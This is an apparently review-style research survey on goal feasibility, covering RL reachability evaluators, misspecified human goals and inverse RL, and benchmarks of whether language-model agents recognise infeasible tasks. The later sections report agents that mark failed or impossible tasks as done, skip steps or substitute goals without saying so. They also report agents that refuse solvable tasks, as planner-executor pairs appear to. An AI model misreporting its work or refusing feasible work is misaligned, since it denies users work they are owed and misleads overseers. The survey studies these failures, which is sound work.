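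In a taxi game with 34 proto-goals, the accepted goals at first covered places the taxi could drive to, and later also places where it could take the passenger. They never included the passenger's destination, which the taxi cannot change. Bagaria and colleagues also checked the control test against the true answers in small worlds containing a clock or randomly flickering pixels. The test classified the goals correctly when it had enough data.

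The reachability test checks only whether the agent could achieve the goal from *some* state, so it would accept a state without the sword even when the agent is already carrying it. The agent's choice of its next goal does depend on its current state, because it samples several novel goals and pursues the one that is closest according to its value network.

### Using the value function to measure reachability

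In 2019, LEAP used an agent's learned values to estimate the distance between sub-goals. Zhao and colleagues found that such estimates are often wrong for infeasible targets, because value networks learn mainly from targets the agent has reached. A separate evaluator may therefore be useful even when the agent already has a value network.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use the value function to choose goals for exploration, where an agent has no task and tries to visit as much of its world as possible. An explorer that always picks the least-visited state will keep choosing places it can't reach, precisely because it never visits them. SUN scores each goal by

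V(s, g) / n_g,

where n_g counts past visits to the goal. V(s, g) is the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps to the goal and γ is the discount factor. A run that never arrives contributes 0.

The paper proves that a goal scores exactly zero, however novel it is, if every policy in the class considered has zero probability of ever reaching it. The result holds in both random and deterministic worlds, but only for the true value function, not a learned estimate.

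The assumption excludes goals that are merely unlikely. Suppose a goal lies just behind a door that opens one time in a thousand. With γ = 0.99, its value is about 0.09. If the agent has been there once, the goal scores 0.09, which is higher than the score of a neighbouring cell with a value of 0.99 and 20 visits. SUN would therefore send the agent to a door that takes a thousand attempts on average to open.

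A score of zero also does not prove that a goal is unreachable, because the value describes the agent's current policy and a better policy might reach the goal. Values between 0 and 1 are ambiguous because V combines the distance to a goal with the probability of reaching it. At γ = 0.99, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in 69 steps has a value of about 0.5, and so does a goal one step away that it reaches half the time. The evaluator's histogram distinguishes these two cases, at least for short distances.

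Yang and colleagues measured how often agents chose unreachable goals in two grid worlds. In one, the agent starts in one of several sealed rooms. In the other, it can wander into a room that it can't leave. When the score included the learned value, agents chose unreachable goals about an eighth as often as when it used novelty alone. Among the versions of SUN, the rate was highest when the agent had to keep one goal for a whole run. The standard version drops a goal as soon as its estimated value falls below its value when chosen, which lets the agent react when a route closes.

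Two rivals to SUN, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, train several value networks and use differences among their estimates as a sign of novelty. The tested version of AdaGoal relies on these differences alone, and it chose unreachable goals throughout training. The estimates for an unreachable goal can keep differing until the agent has failed at it many times, so AdaGoal keeps selecting it. Across nearly all the test environments, SUN's average coverage of the goal space over training was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for AdaGoal, 0.74 for DISCOVER and 0.40 for random movement.

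### Rejecting goals that are hard but reachable

The main objection to all these methods is that they can classify a target as unreachable when the agent merely lacks experience. The evaluator's training rule raises the estimated distance whenever no recorded move arrives at the target, even if the target is reachable and the agent hasn't found it yet. If a door opens on one try in a thousand, an agent that tries it a hundred times has a 90% chance of never seeing it open. Its data would then be identical to data from a solid wall, so no learning rule could distinguish the two.

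An agent that wrongly rejects a reachable target may also never correct the mistake, because if it never goes there, it gets no evidence that it was wrong. If it instead accepts an impossible target, it will fail and can learn from the failure.

Several details of the experiments support this concern. The evaluator's last histogram bar holds every distance from 16 upwards, including infinity, so the evaluator can't distinguish a target 16 steps away from an impossible one. Opposite corners of a 12-by-12 grid are at least 22 moves apart, so that distance also falls in the last bar. A planner can work around this by using nearer sub-goals, if it has any. Yang and colleagues say that SUN's learned values underestimate distant goals, and that this partly explains how it balances distance against novelty. They also note that Bagaria and colleagues found that preferring reachable goals hurt performance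 by favouring easy ones, until they grouped goals by how long each takes.

A low rate of choosing unreachable goals isn't enough to answer the objection either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an agent guided by reachability alone never chose an unreachable goal, because it always chose the state it was already in.

| Experiment | Were infeasible goals accepted? | Were feasible goals rejected? |
|---|---|---|
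| Zhao and colleagues, grid games | Measured | Measured as error in estimated distance, for the agent's current policy |
| Bagaria and colleagues, small test worlds | Measured for control | Measured for control |
| Bagaria and colleagues, larger games | Task success only | Task success only |
| Yang and colleagues, two grid worlds | Measured | Indirect evidence from coverage |
| Yang and colleagues, control tasks | Indirect evidence from coverage | Indirect evidence from coverage |

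Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring the error directly. They compared estimated and true distances for reachable targets, grouped by distance. With the standard mixture, the evaluator improved Skipper's estimates for distant targets, apparently because targets from other runs are often far away. Generator targets seemed to worsen Skipper's estimates for reachable targets, but they improved LEAP's. In both cases, the true distances were measured under the agent's current policy. The results therefore show how accurately the evaluator predicts what the agent can do now, but not how often it rejects something the agent could learn to do.

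Designers can make wrong rejections less likely by keeping goals when their feasibility is uncertain. Bagaria and colleagues do this in part. Their program keeps a goal if the sample of experience used for the tests contains no case of the agent achieving it. But a goal that the agent has never observed still fails the first test, so the agent can't aim for it until it has achieved that goal by accident. SUN has a similar limit because it draws its goals from the agent's past experience, which rules out nonexistent states but also every place the agent hasn't been.

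### From grid worlds to larger systems

Zhao and colleagues built a small grid so that they could calculate the true distance between every pair of states. This let them show that ordinary hindsight leaves errors about impossible targets, that adding specific kinds of examples reduces those errors, and that agents with smaller errors choose fewer impossible sub-goals. The same causes should operate wherever an agent learns mostly from places it has reached.

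The effect sizes are less likely to carry over. The 3% and 5% rates come from one generator in one game, and the researchers designed the test worlds to contain many traps. In Mountain Car, a standard control task where the agent can reach all its goals, novelty alone was enough for good exploration.

Some parts of the methods are also harder to build outside grids. In a grid, the program can check whether the agent has reached a target by testing whether two states are identical. Zhao and colleagues adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that plans in a learned internal representation where states rarely match exactly. They had to build a similarity measure from the internal states and the agent's predictions of reward and value, and they lacked the computing power to produce full results. SUN's visit counts stop working when the agent sees camera images, because almost every image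 is new. Bagaria and colleagues, however, tested their method on larger games with thousands of possible goals, including puzzles based on NetHack. Their agent outperformed the baselines, but this doesn't show how many of the discarded goals were truly impossible.

The agents in these experiments also rejected only goals they had generated themselves. Every map in the sword game has a safe route to the monster, so the task was always possible. A planner that rejected one sub-goal could request another or explore at random. An agent that rejects a user's goal has no such substitute, so if the rejection is wrong, the task doesn't get done.

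## Goals stated by people who misjudge what the system can do

People usually judge for themselves what is feasible before they ask for anything. They rarely request what they think is impossible or mention what they think will happen anyway. A stated goal therefore reflects a person's beliefs about the system as well as their values.

Suppose someone wants a parcel in cell 5 of the corridor but believes that a wall blocks the way after cell 3. They ask the agent to leave the parcel in cell 3, the closest cell to 5 that they think it can reach. If the corridor is actually open, the agent still leaves the parcel in cell 3, two cells short of where they wanted it. A feasibility check on the request wouldn't catch the mistake, because the stated goal is feasible.

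### A specification that works only in the person's model

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, describe such requests with four elements:

- the true goal G*, a set of facts that the person wants to hold at the end
- the person's model of the agent, including what they think each action does
- the agent's real model
- the stated goal, which the person chooses because they expect it to produce the wanted behaviour

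The stated goal is misaligned if the agent has a plan that achieves it but not G*. In the parcel example, every plan that stops in cell 3 does this.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a paper on reward functions, has an example with two switches. Switch A takes a robot to an unsafe end state and switch B takes it to a safe one, and the run then stops. A supervisor wants the safe state but believes that switch A leads there. Suppose the supervisor sets a reward of 1 for pressing A and 0 for pressing B. The best policy ends in the safe state in the supervisor's model, but the robot actually presses A and ends in the unsafe one.

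No other reward for pressing switches would help. If the reward is higher for A, the robot ends in the unsafe state. If it is higher for B, the supervisor will think the reward is wrong. If it is equal for both, the robot may press either. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that sometimes no single reward function gives the wanted result in both models. They conclude that a system should look for the outcomes the person expected rather than the person's one "true" reward.

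The example depends on the supervisor rewarding actions. A reward of 1 for ending in the safe state would succeed in both models, since the robot would press B whatever the supervisor believed. Naming an outcome protects against this confusion, but it didn't help the person with the parcel, because their false belief changed which outcome they named.

### Recovering the true goal by asking questions

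The algorithm in *Goal Alignment* uses both a goal and a plan from a person. In its main example, someone asks a household robot for tea. The robot's shortest plan uses poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the person wants good ones. They also tell the robot to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow their plan, but it can use the plan to work out what result they expected.

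If the robot can achieve the stated goal at all, it proceeds as follows.

1. It simulates the person's plan in the person's model and lists every fact that is true at the end. The list includes the good leaves, the position of the ladder and the fact that the robot used it. The true goal must be somewhere in this list.
2. It checks whether it can make the whole list true in its own model. If so, it does that and asks nothing.
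3. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, such as whether it matters that the robot uses the ladder. If the person says yes, the fact becomes a requirement. If they say no, the robot drops it.
4. It stops when it finds a plan that achieves the requirements and everything it hasn't asked about. If it can't achieve the requirements together, it reports that no plan exists.

The robot chooses its questions partly by looking for unexplained effort. Fetching a ladder is wasted work if any tea will do, but it makes sense if the person wants the good leaves. For each fact f, the robot finds the cheapest plan, in the person's model, that achieves both the stated goal and f. It then sets

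P(f is part of the true goal) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the person's plan − cost of that cheapest plan|),

where β measures how reliably the person picks efficient plans. In the tea example, the algorithm needed 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

The questions have to be specific. If the robot asked "Is tea all you want?", the person would never think to add that the tea should contain water, because they can't imagine tea without it.

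Mechergui and Sreedharan show that the algorithm finds a plan for the true goal whenever one exists, since in the worst case it asks about every fact on the list. If it reports that there is no plan, then none exists for the true goal. For example, if the person says the robot must use the ladder, the robot can correctly report that it can't do what they want, even though it could make tea. The guarantee assumes that the robot already has the person's model, that the person's plan would achieve the true goal in that model, and that every answer is correct.

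They tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, five from each of five domains. To imitate a mistaken user, they deleted one condition from each goal and randomly removed some preconditions and effects from the user's model. The robot needed no questions in 13 problems, including one with 69 facts it could have asked about. In the five block-stacking problems, it asked 84% to 95% of the possible questions. A program supplied the answers from the true goal, so the tests don't show how well people would answer.

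Avoiding questions can also lead to unnecessary work. The robot tries to reproduce every expected fact it hasn't asked about, so it might put a ladder by the cupboard even though neither it nor the person needs one there.

*Expectation Alignment* has a similar method for rewards. Using the person's model, the robot lists the states that every best policy visits, which the person may want it to visit, and the states that no best policy visits, which the person may want it to avoid. It asks about individual states only if it can't satisfy both lists. In 20 combinations of grid type and size, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the given reward as evidence about a true one, violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average. The paper's method guarantees zero violations, but the simplified version of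 inverse reward design couldn't ask questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of modelling the person from the benefit of asking.

### Goals left out because they seem unavoidable

People may also leave out a goal because they think the agent is bound to achieve it. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre but doesn't mention it, because they don't know about the metro and expect to walk through the centre on the way. Some roads are closed, so the agent sends the tourist by metro, and they reach the museum without seeing the city centre.

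Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. In the open corridor, cells 2, 3 and 4 are all bottlenecks on the way to cell 5. Someone who wants the agent to read a meter in cell 3 might therefore say only "go to cell 5", expecting it to pass the meter on the way. If the agent can use a side passage from cell 2 to cell 4, it can satisfy the request without visiting cell 3.

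A new ability adds paths without closing any, so it can remove bottlenecks but not create them. A request that worked well with one agent can therefore fail with a more capable one, even when the person wants and says the same thing.

The method of Tulli and colleagues needs only a set of models the person might have, not the person's exact model. For each model, the program tests whether a state is a bottleneck by giving it a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some path avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The program collects the bottlenecks it finds and works out which combinations the agent can visit on its way to the goal.

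The agent then asks whether the person wants it to visit particular bottlenecks. It starts with those it can't visit under any suitable policy, because one "yes" shows that it can't do everything the person wants, and a "no" removes an obstacle it would have had to ask about eventually. The agent stops asking once it can visit every bottleneck that remains, or once the person has confirmed a combination it can't achieve. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions.

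On grids of 64 cells, the agent asked 3.2 questions on average in three of the four test worlds, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In the fourth world, both agents averaged 3.2. Preparing the questions took more than five minutes even on these small grids.

They also had 54 people compare a robot that asked one targeted question with a robot that asked about everything. In one scenario, participants wanted dark-roast coffee. They believed the robot couldn't get into the fridge or pantry, where the light roast was, so they had no reason to specify the beans. Overall, 68.5% said they would buy the robot that asked one question. The preference was statistically significant in a tour-guide scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions, but not in the coffee scenario, where it asked five.

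The study gives less support to the assumption that people always answer correctly. Participants' responses matched the best course of action only 68.1% of the time, and almost everyone got the questions about loading the coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take the errors as evidence that people and robots had different models of the task. The same errors would undermine the method's guarantee, because one wrong "no" can remove a goal the person cares about.

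### One policy with three explanations

Some systems are given no stated goal and infer one from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Most of these programs assume that people choose well, apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a program can infer without that assumption.

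They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents the person's rationality, including any biases and false beliefs. Suppose a person in the corridor always walks right. Each of these pairs explains that behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Takes the action with the highest reward |
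| Anti-rational | −1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Moves right whatever the reward |

An assistant that accepted the first explanation would help the person go right. One that accepted the second would take them left, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do either. Watching the person in more corridors may not show which explanation is right, because each kind can be extended to fit whatever the person does next.

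The two agents who bet on the weather were assumed to choose rationally. Without that assumption, any reward function fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any correct explanation contains enough information to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore nearly as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the behaviour of the planner also takes little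 code, so a sensible account of a person is about as simple as its exact opposite.

Both results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language that makes the sensible account the shortest. They also conjecture that a sensible account is much longer than the three in the table because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the problem of opposite rewards remains.

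Two explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ enough in length to matter, but the difference depends on the programming language. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability, so an explanation ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. Observations would never reduce that gap, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. However, the code for finding the largest item in a list is usually as long as the code for finding the smallest, and choosing a language that favours the rational explanation would amount to assuming that people are rational.

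Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. A program would need some of these built in, because it can't learn them from observation alone.

### Options the person never considered

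Even if we assume that people are rational, we still have to work out which options they were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they haven't noticed a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

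Reward-learning programs often assume that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). Suppose a shopper sees only a flashy packet and buys it, but the robot assumes that the shopper also saw a dull one. The robot considers two kinds of shopper equally likely. One values the flashy packet at 1 and the dull one at 0, and the other has the reverse values. With β = 1, the first kind would choose the flashy packet over the dull one with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27, so the robot becomes 73% sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging. After five such purchases, it is 99% sure, although it would have learned nothing from them if it had known that the shopper saw only one packet each time.

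Freedman and colleagues measured the harm done when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. They used four grid worlds with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from their own list of options, and a robot inferred the reward from that route while assuming a different list. They measured the harm as regret, which is how much worse the robot then did than a robot with the correct list.

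| Which list contained the best option? | How the lists differed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The robot's list was missing some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both | The robot's list had extra options | −0.04 |
| Both | Each list had options that the other lacked | −0.001 |
| The robot's only | The robot's list had extra options | 0.228 |
| The robot's only | Each list had options that the other lacked | 2.059 |

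The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in the last row comes from rare cases of very high regret. The worst case, at 24.7, accounts for about half of that mean, since each row has 24 cases.

A robot can disastrously misread what a person wants when the person picks the best of several bad routes but the robot's list of possible routes contains only better ones. The person's choice then looks like the worst available, so the robot infers the opposite of what they want. In one example, a person was trying to avoid lava and reach the goal quickly, and the robot concluded that they liked both lava and long routes.

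The first two rows cancel out because swapping the lists turns a case from one row into a case from the other. If the person would choose the same route from either list, any loss in one case is matched by an equal gain in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both arrangements of the lists are also equally likely, the expected regret is 0.

Most of the lists were random, but one test used a realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which in this world meant walking through lava. The robot misinterpreted the person's choice as if they had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, which resulted in a regret of 0.666.

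Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely. This helps less when people misjudge what is possible. The peanut shopper and the person in the lava test both overlooked their best option, which a longer list would still include. Errors are easier to spot when someone chooses an option that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot can then detect that its list is wrong and switch to a safe default.

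### Inferring beliefs and goals together

A program could try to learn both what a person believes and what they want, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows why behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. In a corridor of five cells with two actions, five probabilities completely describe a person's policy, but by Rawat and Rust's count, the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it amount to 56 unknown numbers. Many combinations of these numbers produce the same policy.

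Researchers usually make assumptions about some of the unknowns. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. This assumption fails when someone misjudges a system, as in the earlier example of the robot and the treasure.

When the goal is known, the reverse approach can infer beliefs from behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that professional tennis players serve to win the game. They also limited the form the players' beliefs could take, then estimated how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. Unlike Richens and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a competent agent, this method can also recover mistaken beliefs.

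Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can determine a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the person act in two environments that respond differently enough to those actions. The observer must still assume that the person pursues those rewards rationally and understands both environments, so the proof doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann.

Some researchers estimate a person's beliefs and preferences together by limiting the kinds of mistakes they consider. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues, whose program looked for specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, while inferring what the person wanted. The list of possible biases acts as a normative assumption, and the program can misread any mistake that isn't on it.

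*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program on examples of behaviour labelled with the correct reward. The program treats actions as signs of a goal, not as attempts to achieve it, so it can learn from gestures as well as from clumsy or mistaken attempts. But someone has to supply the correct labels, and a person's false belief could still mislead the program if that belief was rare in the training examples.

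Beliefs also matter when people judge what a system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models an evaluator as assigning a probability to each possible course of events after seeing only part of what happened. An evaluator who sees only that the agent is in cell 5 may be unsure whether it walked there or pulled the lever. A program that has these probabilities can interpret a rating as a judgement of what the evaluator thinks happened, but it needs some way to obtain the probabilities.

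*MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates each agent's beliefs from its behaviour and then infers its rewards given those beliefs. The paper leaves inferring both together to future work. It also warns that recorded behaviour contains little evidence about rewards in situations the agents never entered. False beliefs about feasibility can cause this lack of evidence, because people don't try to reach situations they think they can't reach.

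## Tests of whether language-model agents recognise infeasible tasks

A person who overestimates a system may ask it for something it can't do, and the system then has to detect the problem itself. Researchers have studied this in language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out written instructions by calling tools such as a search engine or a payment service. The grid-world evaluators learned from many recorded moves which targets were out of reach, but a language-model agent usually has only the instruction, a list of tools and whatever it finds along the way.

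Most benchmarks for language-model agents can't measure whether an agent recognises infeasible tasks, because all their tasks have solutions and the score is the share of tasks completed. Stopping when a task looks hopeless never earns an agent a point, and it lowers the agent's score if the agent would otherwise have completed the task. Developers who choose between agents by this score will therefore tend to favour persistent ones.

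### Removing the tools that every success used

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks infeasible by removing tools. They started with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools.

1. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept the successful runs.
2. For each task, a program found the tools that appeared in every successful run.
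3. The program removed those tools and left the others.

Suppose one model books a trip by searching for flights, reserving a seat and paying, while another reads a saved itinerary, then reserves and pays. The program removes the reservation and payment tools but leaves the flight search and the itinerary.

This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Of these, 445 came from BFCL, a benchmark of function calls; 300 from StableToolBench; 184 from API-Bank; and 107 from τ-bench, where the agent deals with retail and airline customers over several turns.

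The instructions required each model to assess, before acting, whether the available tools could complete the task. If a required tool was missing, the model had to reply "STOP" and name that tool. It was not allowed to substitute its own knowledge or unrelated tools. Statements such as "the required tool is not available" also counted as stopping. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the model didn't stop.

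Removing a tool doesn't prove that a task is infeasible. A task is infeasible only if no available policy can complete it, and the program checked only the routes that three models took. Two annotators therefore checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job. For example, the program had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the user's request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators recorded no clear reason for the last five.

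It is also unclear exactly how the tasks were built. Cheng and colleagues say they kept only tasks that all the models completed with the same critical tools. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reported success rate on τ-bench is 16.4%, or about 27 of the benchmark's 165 tasks, far fewer than the 107 infeasible tasks made from those 165. They may have used repeated runs, a looser test of success, or several variants of one task. The annotators' check is therefore better evidence of infeasibility than the method of construction.

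### How often models continued

The table shows six of the nine models in the main comparison. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Success on solvable tasks | False continue rate | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
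| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most solvable tasks but continued working on more than half of the infeasible ones. The largest and smallest Qwen models had nearly the same success rate, but their false continue rates differed by 29 percentage points.

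These averages weight each benchmark equally, so τ-bench makes up a quarter of the average though it has only a tenth of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued on 93.5% of the infeasible tasks from τ-bench but only 28.8% of those from BFCL. If every task counted equally, its rate would be about 44%, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5 and 65% for Qwen3.5-9B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that long chains of dependent steps make a missing tool harder to spot.

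Across the nine models, continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many tokens stopping would save on a given task, because each model stopped on some tasks and continued on others, and the tasks it continued on may have been longer to begin with.

Letting a model write out its reasoning first had mixed effects. It lowered the false continue rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for Qwen3.5-397B. The largest model tended to suggest external services the user could try when it reasoned, and gave short refusals when it didn't. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that training models to reason increased tool hallucination, which includes calling tools that don't exist, even when the training used only mathematics problems and no tools. The results may differ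 because Cheng and colleagues told their models to check the tools first.

A model that suggests external services may have detected the missing tool, but the measure counts it as continuing unless it also says that it can't do the task. This weakness also affects a comparison of two Llama 3.1 models, in which the larger had the higher false continue rate. Among runs with no tool calls, the larger model ended with an explicit refusal 63–76% of the time, compared with 80–88% for the smaller one. In other runs, the larger model offered partial answers or conditional suggestions.

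### Splitting the planner from the executor

Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models in which a planner breaks the task into steps and an executor calls the tools. The eight pairs continued on between 2.6% and 19.6% of infeasible tasks, and the choice of planner affected this rate more than the choice of executor. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B and 4.1% when it planned for GPT-5.5. These pairs also used fewer tokens to stop, about 1,200 to 1,300 instead of 2,400.

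The proposed explanation is that a planner must list the abilities a task requires before anyone acts, which exposes a missing tool early. But a planner that had become quicker to refuse would produce the same numbers, and the researchers never ran the pairs on tasks known to be solvable. The annotators' sample implies that about 5% of the "infeasible" tasks were still solvable (confidence interval 3.2% to 8.6%). A perfect judge would continue on those tasks, but the best pair continued on only 2.6% of all the tasks, which suggests that it refused some it could have done.

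### Counting wrong refusals

An agent that always stops has a false continue rate of zero, so the rate means little without a count of the solvable tasks the agent wrongly refused. Cheng and colleagues don't report that count separately. Their combined score gives a point for stopping on an infeasible task or completing a solvable one, but it doesn't distinguish wrong refusals from failed attempts, since neither earns a point.

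The combined score also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On τ-bench, 107 of the 272 tasks are infeasible, so an agent that refused everything would score 39.3%, while none of the nine models scored above 37.1%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the same agent would score about 37%, below GPT-5.5's 61.2%.

The combined score for each planner-executor pair uses the executor's success rate when working alone. A planner that refused every task would therefore get a perfect score on the infeasible tasks and full credit for the executor's work on the solvable ones.

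The single-model results suggest that GPT-5.5 is better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at telling infeasible tasks from solvable ones. To match GPT-5.5's false continue rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to stop on 57% of the infeasible tasks where it now continues. If it did this at random, and stopped equally often on solvable tasks, its success rate would fall from 59.6% to about 26%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5. This comparison assumes that the models worked on the solvable tasks under the same instruction to stop and were about equally able to complete them.

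### Correct answers without the tools

Some models gave correct answers to tasks whose necessary tools were missing. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks during training, which would mean that ordinary benchmark scores overstate what agents can do.

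A model may have memorised the answer to a task, or it may know the fact or do the calculation without having seen that task. In either case, it broke the instruction not to substitute its own knowledge, but it was right that it could produce the answer. These tasks are infeasible only under the rules of the test, so continuing on one is weaker evidence of a misjudgement than continuing on a task that requires a real payment.

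The paper's figures make it hard to tell how common such answers were. For every model and benchmark, the count of correct completions equals the number of tasks on which the model continued. If those counts are right, no model ever failed after continuing, yet the paper also reports how many tokens models used when they continued and failed.

### Contradictions found partway through a task

The missing tools in these tests are apparent from the start, but an agent may also discover that a task is impossible after doing most of it. To test this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, ran agents on tasks with an impossible part and froze the runs at a point where the agent had done the earlier steps and the obstacle was visible on the page. They then gave different models the full record up to that point and asked each for its next action.

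In one task, the agent had to sort a list of incidents by a column called "Company eye". The benchmark's designers had generated the name at random, and no such column existed. An agent based on GPT-4o selected the "Company" column instead, although it could have reported the task as infeasible.

A language model judged the responses. It gave 2 points for reporting the problem, 1 for hesitating or searching further, and 0 for acting as though the task were possible. Here is how often some of the models received 0 on unachievable goals:

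| Model | Acted as though the goal were achievable |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% |

Few of the other responses clearly reported the problem. If the published averages are the judge's points divided by two, GPT-4o reported it about 8% of the time and hesitated about a third of the time.

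Some agents skipped the impossible step and submitted the rest as finished. One agent, told to order six laptops with a configuration option that didn't exist, set the quantity and moved to place the order. Zhang and colleagues found that when agents skipped a step, their written reasoning mostly showed no sign that they had noticed the obstacle. The researchers interpret this as a failure to follow the whole instruction rather than deliberate concealment.

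The researchers chose moments where failure was likely, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. An agent that hesitated might have reported the problem one step later. Small differences between models mean little, since the judge agreed with human annotators only 76% of the time on a sample covering all the benchmark's categories.

### Infeasible tasks on a computer desktop

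Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Thirty of their 90 tasks had contradictory or infeasible goals, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition on a disk too small to hold it. Nine models showed an intention to pursue these goals blindly in an average of 87.4% of cases, with rates from 70.0% for Claude Opus 4 to 96.6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

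Nearly half of the 30 tasks are impossible. Others can be carried out but defeat their own purpose, such as protecting confidential files by giving every user full access to them. The 87.4% figure therefore includes both failures to recognise impossible tasks and failures to recognise bad instructions. The researchers also refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. The 30 tasks don't test whether a more cautious agent would refuse reasonable requests.

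Both kinds of error appear in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. Of these tasks, 27 were infeasible. Before the agent could change anything, a separate stage inspected files and open windows, ran harmless commands and searched the web. It then either refused the task or passed its findings to a planner. Qwen3.7-Plus ran every stage.

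This check rejected 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the 334 others, so excessive caution can't explain its success. But with only 27 infeasible tasks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 55% to 87%. The result comes from one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that an agent can judge feasibility better if it investigates first.

The agent failed 71 of the 361 tasks, and 64 of those runs ended with a false claim of completion. The stage that carried out the tasks could declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then marked the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The case shows that an agent's final report can omit a problem that appears in its reasoning.

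### Predicting success on possible tasks

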